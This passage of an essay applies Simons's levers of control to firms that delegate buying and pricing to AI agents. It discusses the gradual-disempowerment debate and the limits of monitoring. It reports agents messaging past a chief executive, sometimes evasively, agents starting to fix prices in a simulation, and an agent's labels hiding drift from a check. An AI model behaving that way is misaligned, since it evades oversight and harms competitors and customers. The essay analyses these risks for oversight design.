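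Two documents make that change look less complete. In one, Mosseri said he personally wanted to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg answered that time was a proxy for how Instagram was doing against competitors. The other, from 2022, listed "milestones" for average daily use, rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg denied that the milestones were goals and said they were what Meta would expect to see if it did good work.

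The distinction is real, since a company can forecast a number without asking anyone to reach it. But if managers expect good work to produce 46 minutes, an employee whose project reduces viewing will have to justify it, whatever the document calls the number. It would help to know whether anyone's bonus or promotion depended on that number. The plaintiff's lawyers picked these documents because they were damaging, so the documents can show that time spent still mattered to Meta's leaders, but not how it ranked against their other aims.

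A second trial, in a case brought by American states, began in Oakland in August. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). Meta denied the states' allegations but agreed a week later to pay up to $17 billion, ending the trial without a verdict.

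The settlement terms show that leaders can still overrule an engagement measure when they have to. Meta used to set targets for the time people spent on its platforms. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that users under 18 will now have a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift, and can choose a feed without algorithmic personalisation.

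Meta was willing to go further if its rivals did the same. According to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), Meta will pay 30 per cent of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety features and pay a matching sum between them. The daily limit for teenagers will fall from two hours to one only if YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat agree to similar steps, presumably because Meta expects teenagers would otherwise spend the second hour on a rival's app.

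## Which management controls keep delegated operations within a chosen strategy?

Meta's two-hour default for teenagers limits how long its recommender can keep them watching, but not what they watch. Managers have other ways to influence work they delegate, which Robert Simons of Harvard Business School sorted into four "levers of control". His *Control in an Age of Empowerment* (1995) argues that most managers think of control too narrowly, as measuring progress against plans. Simons was writing about employees with initiative, but a firm that hands its purchasing or pricing to an AI agent has a similar problem. Its leaders want the agent to find good options without taking the firm in a direction they would not choose.

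### Simons's four levers

A belief system is the set of values and purposes that senior managers keep repeating so that people look for useful things to do without being told. At Johnson & Johnson, senior managers regularly meet subordinates to review the company's credo, which sets out its responsibilities to customers, employees, local communities and stockholders. Simons thinks the credo guided the company's search for solutions in the crisis over its painkiller Tylenol. Belief systems usually fail through cynicism. If employees see senior managers ignoring the credo, they will ignore it too.

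A boundary system states what people may not do. Some boundaries concern conduct. General Electric, for example, banned price fixing, improper payments and improper cost allocation on government contracts. Other boundaries are strategic. The payroll company Automatic Data Processing lists types of business its managers must avoid, and a construction company keeps a "turkey list" of unprofitable projects, such as sewage plants. Companies often set boundaries too late. General Electric, for instance, adopted each of its codes after a crisis. Boundaries can also be too tight, so *Levers of Control*, a guide from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, recommends reviewing them often.

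Diagnostic controls compare results with goals and report the exceptions. The retailer Nordstrom measured its salespeople's sales per hour to support its reputation for service. Some employees claimed that supervisors pressed them to under-report their hours, which would raise the figure, and Nordstrom paid more than $15 million to settle. Simons (1994) writes in *Levers of Control* that these systems are both powerful and potentially dangerous because managers pay little attention to them.

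With an interactive control, senior managers regularly and personally use a system to question subordinates. When PepsiCo's weekly market-share figures arrived, 60 or 70 people started working on them because they knew senior managers would ask what had changed and why. At *USA Today*, weekly meetings about advertising figures led to new services, including a market survey for car advertisers. Managers usually go wrong by trying to do this with everything, which overloads people and makes the analysis superficial.

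### What limits and targets leave open

A prohibition removes options but doesn't rank the ones that remain. Under the espresso firm's age limit on used machines, for example, the buying agent could still stock up for either cafés or hotels. Simons regards this freedom as the point of a boundary, since telling people exactly what to do would discourage initiative. A firm could keep adding prohibitions until only one direction was left, but together they would amount to an instruction and remove the discretion the firm meant to delegate.

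Diagnostic controls have a different weakness. They can show that a firm is failing to do what it intended, but not that it is succeeding at something else. In the espresso firm's first year, a target report would have shown the hotel plan almost exactly on course and omitted the rental business, which had no target because nobody had planned it. Simons (1991), in *Strategic Orientation and Top Management Attention to Control Systems*, describes such controls as oriented to past and present strategies.

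Interactive control is meant to fill this gap. Managers at *USA Today* looked for unexpected successes as well as shortfalls. A manager at the espresso firm who asked about both would probably have heard about the rentals by June.

### Do later studies support the framework?

Simons's 1991 study covered 30 businesses in the American health care products industry. In 19 of them, top managers used only one control system interactively and used the rest diagnostically. Six used all their systems interactively, but only for eight to 12 months during a crisis, after a merger or under a new boss. The other five used none interactively.

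The managers' choices were often surprising. Managers of low-cost businesses spent little time on cost reports, because their staff already understood costs. They asked about projects involving new technology, which could ruin a low-cost producer. The study shows where managers focused, but it didn't test whether interactive control improved results. The sample was Johnson & Johnson and companies it considered competitors.

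*Taking Stock of Research on the Levers of Control with Meta-Analytic Methods* (2023) combined 58 samples with 10,374 observations. It found that organisations use the four levers together, and that the levers are related to performance through the capabilities they help build. But the results depended partly on how researchers had defined diagnostic control. *A Conceptual Development of Simons’ Levers of Control Framework* (2012) had already linked the field's mixed results to ill-defined concepts. Much of the evidence also comes from surveys, which can't easily show whether using the levers improves performance or successful firms simply have more time for practices such as meetings.

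Research on organisational control in general is more favourable, though it doesn't test Simons's four categories. Kreutzer and Walter (2024) analysed 293 articles and found broad support for the main ideas. Sihag and Rijsdijk, in *Organizational Controls and Performance Outcomes*, drew on 120 samples and found benefits from controlling results, controlling behaviour, and "clan control", which works through a shared culture.

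Simons's framework mostly leaves out clan control. Knowles (2023) notes in *Enhancement of Simons Levers of Control framework* that the levers are formal controls and that other scholars have pointed out the lack of informal ones. In the firms that researchers studied, people also talked to one another, copied respected colleagues and worried about their reputations. Some of the apparent success of the formal levers may have depended on these informal influences, so a firm can't assume that the levers will work as well on an AI agent.

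### The levers applied to an AI agent

The espresso firm could use all four levers on an agent that buys machines and on another that sets prices.

| Lever | Buying agent | Pricing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief system | "Pay more for a machine we can repair the same day" | "Regular customers should not feel cheated when they compare invoices" |
| Boundary system | No order above €2,000, and no more than €10,000 a week to one supplier | No price below cost, and no contact with competitors |
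| Diagnostic control | Monthly report on cost per machine and late deliveries | Monthly report on margins and lost customers |
| Interactive control | Managers question ten purchases and ask what the agent rejected | Managers ask why ten customers got the prices they did |

A written purpose is in one way easier to use with an agent than with staff, because the agent can read it before every purchase and won't become cynical if the managing director ignores it. But the agent also has values from its developer's training. Park describes three levels of control: the supplier trains the model, the firm writes the instructions and designs the workflow, and employees ask the questions. A firm that buys a commercial model can change only the last two. Recruits also bring their own values, but a firm can choose among many more candidates than leading AI suppliers.

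Boundaries change more when the work is delegated to an AI agent. Simons describes firms that dismiss a manager for adding $50 to an expense report, so that everyone else sees the consequences. An agent presumably doesn't fear dismissal, and removing one copy teaches the others nothing. But the firm can make many forbidden actions impossible. If the payment system rejects orders above €2,000, the limit holds however the agent interprets its instructions. The agent could still split a €6,000 order into three, so the firm needs the weekly limit as well.

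Holmström proposes putting such limits in a "delegation contract", an internal record of what an agent may do in one particular workflow. It sets out the agent's purpose, its permissions, the evidence it needs before acting, when it must stop and call a person, and its level of autonomy. For example, an agent that answers billing enquiries might be allowed to send standard replies about invoices but not to waive fees, and be required to pass on any claim of hardship. The firm reapproves the contract after an incident, a change of policy or an update to the model. Managers rarely need to repeat approval for a clerk, but an agent's habits can change overnight when its supplier releases a new version. Holmström supports the proposal with reasoning and does not report results from firms that tried it.

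The firm should take the figures in its diagnostic reports from bank and stock records, not from the agent's own account of its work. Dixon similarly distinguishes the confidence an AI system reports from its reliability, which the firm has to establish from past results.

Interactive control is the hardest lever to transfer to an agent. Managers can question an agent, and they can also rerun the same decision with one fact changed, which they could never do with a human buyer. If the agent says it chose small machines because they were in better condition, managers can give it the same auction list with the conditions reversed. This is a better test than asking for an explanation, which may sound convincing without describing what produced the choice.

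But PepsiCo's meetings also influenced the people who attended, who prepared for the questions and learned what worried their superiors. A meeting won't affect an agent's purchases the next month unless someone changes its instructions or gives it the minutes. The agent also misses informal conversations. Simons observes that managers in small organisations share values and learn about changes while eating or travelling together. A technician may mention to a colleague at lunch that three hotels are unhappy with their new machines, and a human buyer at the same table would hear it.

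### A quarterly check for drift

Neither limits nor targets reveal an unplanned direction, so managers need other evidence to ask questions about. One option is to compare the firm's stated goals with where it spends its money.

Suppose the espresso firm's agent spends €200,000 a quarter. The managing director states her priorities as shares of that spending, and an employee who doesn't manage the agent records the actual shares.

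| Spending on | Stated | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for hotels | 50% | 49% | 46% | 42% | 38% |
| Machines for large cafés | 25% | 25% | 24% | 24% | 23% |
| Rental machines for small cafés | 10% | 11% | 15% | 20% | 26% |
| Spare parts and training | 15% | 15% | 15% | 14% | 13% |
| Drift, in percentage points | | 1 | 5 | 10 | 16 |

To calculate the drift, the employee adds up the differences from the stated shares, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halves the total. The result is the share of spending that would have to move to match the priorities. In the fourth quarter, the differences are 12, 2, 16 and 2, which add up to 32, so the drift is 16 points.

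The firm holds a review when drift reaches 10 points, which happens in the third quarter. A much lower threshold would waste time on reviews triggered by delayed orders. If the firm started exactly on its stated shares and a €20,000 hotel order was delayed until the next quarter, that alone would produce a drift of 5.6 points.

A check against the previous quarter would not trigger a review all year, because spending never moves by more than 6 points between quarters. A total can also hide the collapse of a small priority. Spending on spare parts and training could fall from 15 to 6 per cent and add only 9 points to the total, so each category needs its own limit.

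By the time of the review, the agent has spent €92,000 on rental machines instead of the planned €60,000. Whether this is a problem depends on facts that aren't in the table, and managers would have to ask:

- Why did it happen? Hotels may have ordered less, or the agent may have found small machines a better bargain.
- What did it displace? Hotels may now be waiting longer for their machines.
- Does it make money once the firm counts costs in other budgets, such as technicians' time?
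- What would it cost to stop now, and what would it cost in a year?
- Would the managers approve this business if somebody proposed it today?

If hotels are waiting nine weeks because the money went into rentals, the managing director should probably stop the drift by capping rental purchases. If hotels have postponed their renovations and the rental machines would be easy to sell, she can tolerate the drift, but she should set a ceiling and a date, perhaps 20 per cent until June. Otherwise she will have accepted the new business without deciding to.

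If she would approve the business today, she should adopt it and restate the shares, for instance as 40 per cent for hotels and 20 per cent for rentals. Restating them makes her say what hotels will lose and keeps the check from raising the same alarm every quarter until everyone ignores it. Adopting the business turns an emergent strategy into a deliberate one from then on.

### Drift that the accounts don't show

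The check depends on how the firm classifies its purchases. Some machines suit both a hotel's breakfast room and a small café. Suppose that in the fourth quarter the agent records such machines as hotel purchases, though they end up as café rentals, and that they account for 12 per cent of spending. The table would then show 50 per cent for hotels and 14 per cent for rentals. Measured drift would fall from 16 points to 4, so nobody would call a review. The agent may have labelled the machines honestly, since each label was reasonable at the time of purchase. The firm could correct this by classifying each machine according to the customer who received it.

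Other changes would not appear even then. Hotels could still receive half the spending while the agent switched to cheaper machines that only budget hotels want. The agent could also move every order to one supplier and leave the firm dependent on it. Technicians might spend most of their week on small cafés, since their time does not come out of the buying budget. Purchases the agent rejected leave no entry unless the firm tells it to keep a list. Managers have to talk to the technicians and visit some customers to find such changes.

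### Practice and its costs

In the second phase of Anthropic's office shop, an AI chief executive set targets and banned low margins, and a person had to approve every purchase. Anthropic also changed the models, tools and procedures, so the shop's better results don't show how much the targets or the approvals contributed.

Anthropic and OpenAI rely heavily on boundaries and monitoring to manage their own research agents. An automated monitor that checks each action can stop a dangerous command, but it is much less suited to detecting that thousands of permitted actions are taking research in a new direction.

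The clearest drawback of control at these companies is delay. Agents spend a lot of time waiting for people, though some of that time they are waiting for new instructions rather than approval. Both companies employ people who understand AI unusually well, so the same control might be a greater burden for an ordinary firm.

Interactive control takes working time. If 65 people at PepsiCo each spent half a day a week on the market-share figures, that was the work of six or seven full-time employees. The espresso firm's quarterly check would take only four working days if one person prepared it in two days and four people met for half a day. At €400 a day, it would cost €1,600, or 0.8 per cent of what the agent spends.

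### Who has time to ask?

A firm with 50 such agents would need 200 working days a quarter for the same check, or more than three full-time employees. The meetings would also need senior managers, who can't delegate their part without losing the benefit. This is the most serious practical objection to interactive control. Firms delegate largely to save managers' attention, and the lever most likely to reveal a new strategy uses up that attention again. Simons's results support the objection, since the businesses that made every system interactive reported great stress and gave up the practice within about a year.

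One reply is that AI can do the searching. A program could sort a year's purchases by size, supplier, customer and guarantee, and list what had changed most, including changes nobody had thought to measure. Managers would then discuss five patterns instead of searching 5,000 invoices for them.

This would help, but it moves part of the problem into the analysis. Park points out that AI systems that sort cases and summarise documents for managers also influence what reaches them. Trumpler and colleagues count interpreting and prioritising information as itself a form of delegated authority, with people left to validate the interpretation and set the objectives. If the same model does the buying and the analysis, its analysis may leave out its own preference for small machines because it classes that preference as normal. The firm can reduce this risk by using another supplier's model for the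 analysis, choosing some of the categories itself, and having managers read a few purchases picked at random, although the analysis will still miss anything that nobody recorded.

Managers will therefore have to choose which agents to question closely, and the size of an agent's budget is a poor guide. Simons describes a low-cost maker of hospital supplies whose senior managers met for several days each month to discuss about a dozen emerging technologies, because they feared a breakthrough elsewhere more than a rise in costs. By the same reasoning, the espresso firm might review an agent that buys €100,000 of electricity only through a monthly report, but closely question the one that spends €40,000 on used machines, because its purchases affect which customers the firm will have next year.

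## Does handing over operations hand over strategy?

Managers who can question only a few of their agents closely have to leave the rest to work within limits and targets. The argument that such a firm also hands over its strategy has three premises:

1. Much of an organisation's realised strategy is emergent.
2. Emergent strategy forms from many operating and investment decisions.
3. AI systems will make those decisions.

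If all three are true, AI systems will form much of the organisation's strategy, whatever goals its leaders state.

The second premise has the best support, from cases such as Intel and the chemical company Bower studied. Those cases also show that some strategy is emergent, but not how much. The third premise is a forecast. AI laboratories have handed much of the work of writing and running software to AI, but people there still choose the broad direction.

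The argument also needs an unstated premise, that the AI system's instructions leave several directions open and its own choices determine which one the firm takes. The system shapes strategy only where both conditions hold. Intel's production managers made every monthly allocation, but anyone else following the same rule would have made the same ones, so whoever wrote the rule did more to shape the result.

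"Much" can also shrink on the way to the conclusion. Suppose half of a firm's strategy is emergent, AI agents make half of the decisions behind it, and their instructions leave half of those decisions open. The agents then form an eighth of the strategy. (Nobody knows the real shares, and strategies are hard to count.)

### Influencing, determining and recovering a strategy

People who discuss this argument often have different conclusions in mind, and some of those conclusions need far more evidence than others.

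| Conclusion | What it needs besides delegation | In the espresso firm |
|---|---|---|
| AI influences strategy | The agent's choices lean in a direction that affects customers, suppliers or costs | The agent prefers small machines, so salespeople have more to offer small cafés |
| AI determines strategy in some areas | The instructions leave several directions open, and nobody reviews the pattern and changes it in time | Rentals grow to a quarter of spending without a review |
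| People can no longer recover the strategy | The alternatives cost too much, or nobody can carry them out any more | The hotels have left, and so have the technicians who could fit large machines |

It is easy to show that an AI system influences a firm's strategy, but this doesn't mean much, since a spreadsheet with a wrong formula can influence strategy too. One way to test whether the system determines the firm's course is to change the model and keep everything else the same. If the firm drifts into rentals with only one model, that model determined its course, but if it does so with every model, the instructions or the market did. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, the choice of model affected whether agents started fixing prices.

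Losing the ability to recover a strategy is different from handing it over. A firm could let an agent set its prices for ten years and take the job back within a month if it had kept people who knew how to do it. A firm can also lose this ability without AI, as Firestone did when its old tyre plants kept it from changing strategy.

For this reason, figures on how much companies use AI are poor evidence of lost control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who use AI to write all their code haven't necessarily lost any power, and suggests interviewing users as well as counting them. A firm could also record how often managers overrule its AI agents, and test once a year whether its staff can still do the work themselves.

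### The case for a gradual loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that people could permanently lose control, though it is about whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't function without people's labour and thought. If AI replaces that labour, institutions lose a reason to serve people and may drift away from what people want. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly.

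Leaders of a firm face a similar check because they need staff, who can object, refuse or leave. Unlike Lipsky's welfare workers, the Robodebt software could not make exceptions to a routine. A firm that replaces its staff with AI agents loses an unplanned check on its direction. Staff can also obstruct a good strategy, so losing this check may sometimes help.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms into delegating decisions about investment, supply chains and resources, because AI systems will eventually make these decisions better and faster. They also expect firms to stop developing people's skills in work they plan to automate. If the espresso firm expects an agent to buy its machines in two years, it has little reason to train a buyer now, and it will then need the agent because nobody on staff can do the job. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence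 could become irreversible and might end in human extinction. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar loss of control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. SiliconANGLE's *The quiet erosion of agency in the age of AI* (2026) applies the idea to a single company, which loses agency when its people stop setting direction and only supervise. But a series of sensible steps can also turn out well, as it did for Intel when its production managers moved it out of memory chips this way.

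### Why others expect people to keep control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that handing decisions to AI could be a very good outcome if the AI shares people's aims. Its reasons are that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that better decisions could increase their effective control over events. Its guess is that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as large a risk as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

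The same reasoning could lead a firm's owner to let an agent decide what the firm buys. She would still have good reason to keep the ability to take back control of purchasing, since she can't be sure that the agent, or its next version, will keep serving her aims. The reply also raises the question of why people can't deal with problems as they emerge. They can if they notice the problem while they still have alternatives, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will.

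Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, which may stop or reverse a trend. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they answer mainly that companies would use their growing economic power to influence politics and culture. Yet resistance can work. Lawsuits by American states made Meta agree to limit teenagers' use of its apps, though this came long after Meta had built its business on recommenders.

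The best-known case for continued human control is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that people can control an AI system without approving its every action. People can audit the system periodically, monitor it for unusual behaviour, give it access only to what it needs and make its actions reversible. A circuit breaker can stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the pessimists that requiring a person to approve every action usually fails, because the person approves actions without checking them or the firm loses to a less careful rival, but they regard this as an extreme form of oversight. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do.

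They are confident partly because they predict that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI. For instance, they predict that it won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. The tournament in which the best models beat managers at predicting the success of new ventures is some evidence against this, although it was about business and the managers weren't trained forecasters.

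*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* takes Narayanan to accept that AI may make most of a chief executive's decisions, and asks what would be left for human brains to do. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, people would still handle specification and oversight. How much strategy they keep depends on what they specify.

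### What leaders hold when they set goals and limits

Leaders who give AI agents only goals and limits have something close to an umbrella strategy. They control the limits, and the agents' choices within those limits form the pattern.

In a process strategy, leaders control how strategy is made. With AI agents, this means choosing the model, its data, its measures and its permissions. In a small firm, people who have never thought of themselves as strategists may make these choices. In this example, the espresso firm sets up its buying agent over a few weeks.

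| Choice | Equivalent with human staff | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and spending limits | Setting an umbrella strategy | Managing director |
| Which model to use | Hiring and promotion | IT contractor |
| Which records the agent can read | Deciding which reports and meetings staff have access to | IT contractor |
| How to score its purchases | Targets and bonuses | Bookkeeper |
| What it may do without asking | Approval procedures | Managing director and bookkeeper |

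The contractor connects the agent to the auction listings and stock records, but leaves out the repair records because they are in an old program. The agent can see that small machines leave the stockroom quickly, but not that technicians spend half their week repairing them. The bookkeeper scores purchases by cost per machine, which also favours small ones. The managing director's goals mention hotels and cafés equally, but the contractor and the bookkeeper have tilted the firm towards small machines, and so towards cafés, without thinking about customers.

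People still write most of the structural context, but this only partly supports the objection that they therefore keep control of strategy. The people who write it may not be the firm's leaders, and they may not know what they are deciding. If a contractor chose some parts for convenience and a bookkeeper chose others out of habit, nobody is really pursuing a process strategy. The managing director could turn this arrangement into a process strategy by testing several models on last year's auctions, choosing the records herself and approving the score.

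Part of the context also comes from outside the firm, from the model's developer. Park notes that AI can propose options for managers, sort cases and condense documents. A manager who relies on a model for all three learns about the firm largely from that model's output, even when she revises the agent's goals. Other agents can also write part of the context, as Seymour Cash did for Claudius.

The manager may remain formally responsible throughout. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people develop a "zone of indifference", where they accept decisions without examining them. A firm may then keep a manager in the process mainly to take the blame for outcomes she can't control, an arrangement known as a moral crumple zone. The paper suggests making approval a little harder, so that people have to think about the decisions that matter.

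### Would obedient agents leave less to emerge?

Agents might produce less emergent strategy than managers do, because agents follow instructions more closely and have no careers to advance. The packaging group's division head, for example, backed the fibre line partly to get promoted.

But obedience prevents only the strategies that come from departing from instructions. Intel's managers took the company out of its original business by following their rule, and the buying agent that fills the stockroom with small machines is also following instructions. Delegating to agents may therefore produce fewer strategies that someone champions and more that nobody argued for. Those would be harder to notice because nobody would be asking for money to pursue them.

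*MiniCorp* (2026) describes AI agents running a company and behaving in ways that their roles did not specify, sometimes evasively. The quality engineer could find defects but couldn't put a batch on hold, so it had to ask the supply-chain agent. The two sent each other 1,299 of the company's 15,970 messages without going through the chief executive. This is evidence that patterns can form among agents as they do among staff. However, the two agents bypassed the chief executive because of how the designers had divided authority, and a habit of passing messages does not amount to a strategy.

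A different objection is that AI can't do strategy at all. In a debate published by Csaszar and colleagues, the strategy scholar Teppo Felin argues that language models learn only from the past, while strategy needs new theories about what causes success. He says a model trained on all scientific writing up to 1633 would have rejected Galileo's claim that the Earth moves around the Sun. Felipe Csaszar replies that people also learn only from the past, and that AI could learn strategy if scholars found ways to verify which strategies work.

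Strategy can emerge no matter who is right. The clerk who bought 60 machines at auction had no theory of the rental market. If Felin is right, an agent could still move a firm into a new business through thousands of purchases, and it would be less able than a good manager to tell whether the business made sense.

### Don't firms already delegate to managers?

Middle managers made many of the choices that leaders later called strategy, so leaders didn't have full control even before delegating to AI. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay by a self-described newcomer to the field, argues that American schools, media and government were already drifting towards measurable results, at the expense of their purposes, before AI arrived. The essay mostly combines other people's research and doesn't prove such a broad claim. But its point about the starting position is useful, because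 a firm run by agents should be compared with real firms, including Wells Fargo, rather than an imaginary one in which everybody carries out the leaders' plan.

Agents still differ from managers in ways that matter for strategy. Copies of one model share its biases, and they can make thousands of decisions before a quarterly meeting. Managers also learn from their decisions. A product manager who has misjudged a few markets may later run the firm, and will remember those mistakes when she reviews proposals. If agents do the product managers' work, the firm may have nobody with that experience to promote in 15 years. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) treats it as an open research question how replacing middle managers' work with AI affects top management.

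Agents have one clear advantage over managers, which is that a firm can record everything they do. It can search every message between two agents, including the kind of agreement that two managers would make over lunch and never write down. Complete records would make many emergent strategies easier to find.

They won't necessarily make an organisation understandable, though. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents* raises the possibility that people could understand every agent and still not understand an organisation made up of many specialised ones. Suppose the company that sells till software uses three agents. One closes support tickets quickly, another cuts unused technician hours, and a third offers discounts to customers who are about to leave. Each agent's records show reasonable decisions. Someone would have to read all three sets of records together, and ask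 how they are connected, to see that the company has moved from competing on support to competing on price.

### Does competition erode control or protect it?

Competition gives firms a strong reason to remove people from decisions, and the reason grows as they automate more, so it is strongest for the last decision people still make. Pistillo and colleagues explain this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when part of it speeds up. Suppose launching a product takes five consecutive stages, each of which takes people ten days and an agent one day. Handing over one stage cuts the total from 50 days to 41, which makes the firm about 1.2 times as fast. Once people keep only the final decision to launch, the process takes 14 days. Handing over that decision as well cuts it to five, which makes the firm 2.8 times as fast as it was with the human decision.

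This applies to approvals that hold up the work, but much less to reviews done alongside it. The espresso firm's quarterly check takes little effort and delays no purchases, so a rival that skipped it would gain very little. A later review is enough for decisions the firm can undo, but anything that might commit it to a ten-year lease or an illegal agreement with competitors still needs approval beforehand.

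Firms that control their AI badly can also lose out to competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Waymo was careful and became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They believe poor safety contributed to both failures. But regulators took away Cruise's licence, so the market didn't act alone. A car crash is also much easier to see than a gradual change of strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that firms often compete by cutting safety when other people suffer the harm, and that regulation may be needed to stop them.

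Even when competition works well, it corrects a change in strategy only if the change loses money, so a firm can stay solvent while departing from the strategy its leaders chose. If the owners of the German petrol stations with pricing software had meant to compete on low prices, they could not have learned from their higher margins that they had stopped doing so.

It also needs rivals that behave differently. Some strategy scholars argue that a tool available to everyone can't give any firm a lasting advantage. Csaszar answers that firms will use AI in different ways, as Amazon and Google found uses for the internet that others had missed. If he is right, a firm whose agents neglect its best customers will probably lose them to a rival and notice the loss. But if four espresso firms use the same model and all gradually stop serving hotels, the hotels have no better supplier to move to, and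 none of the firms sees a competitor making money from hotels.
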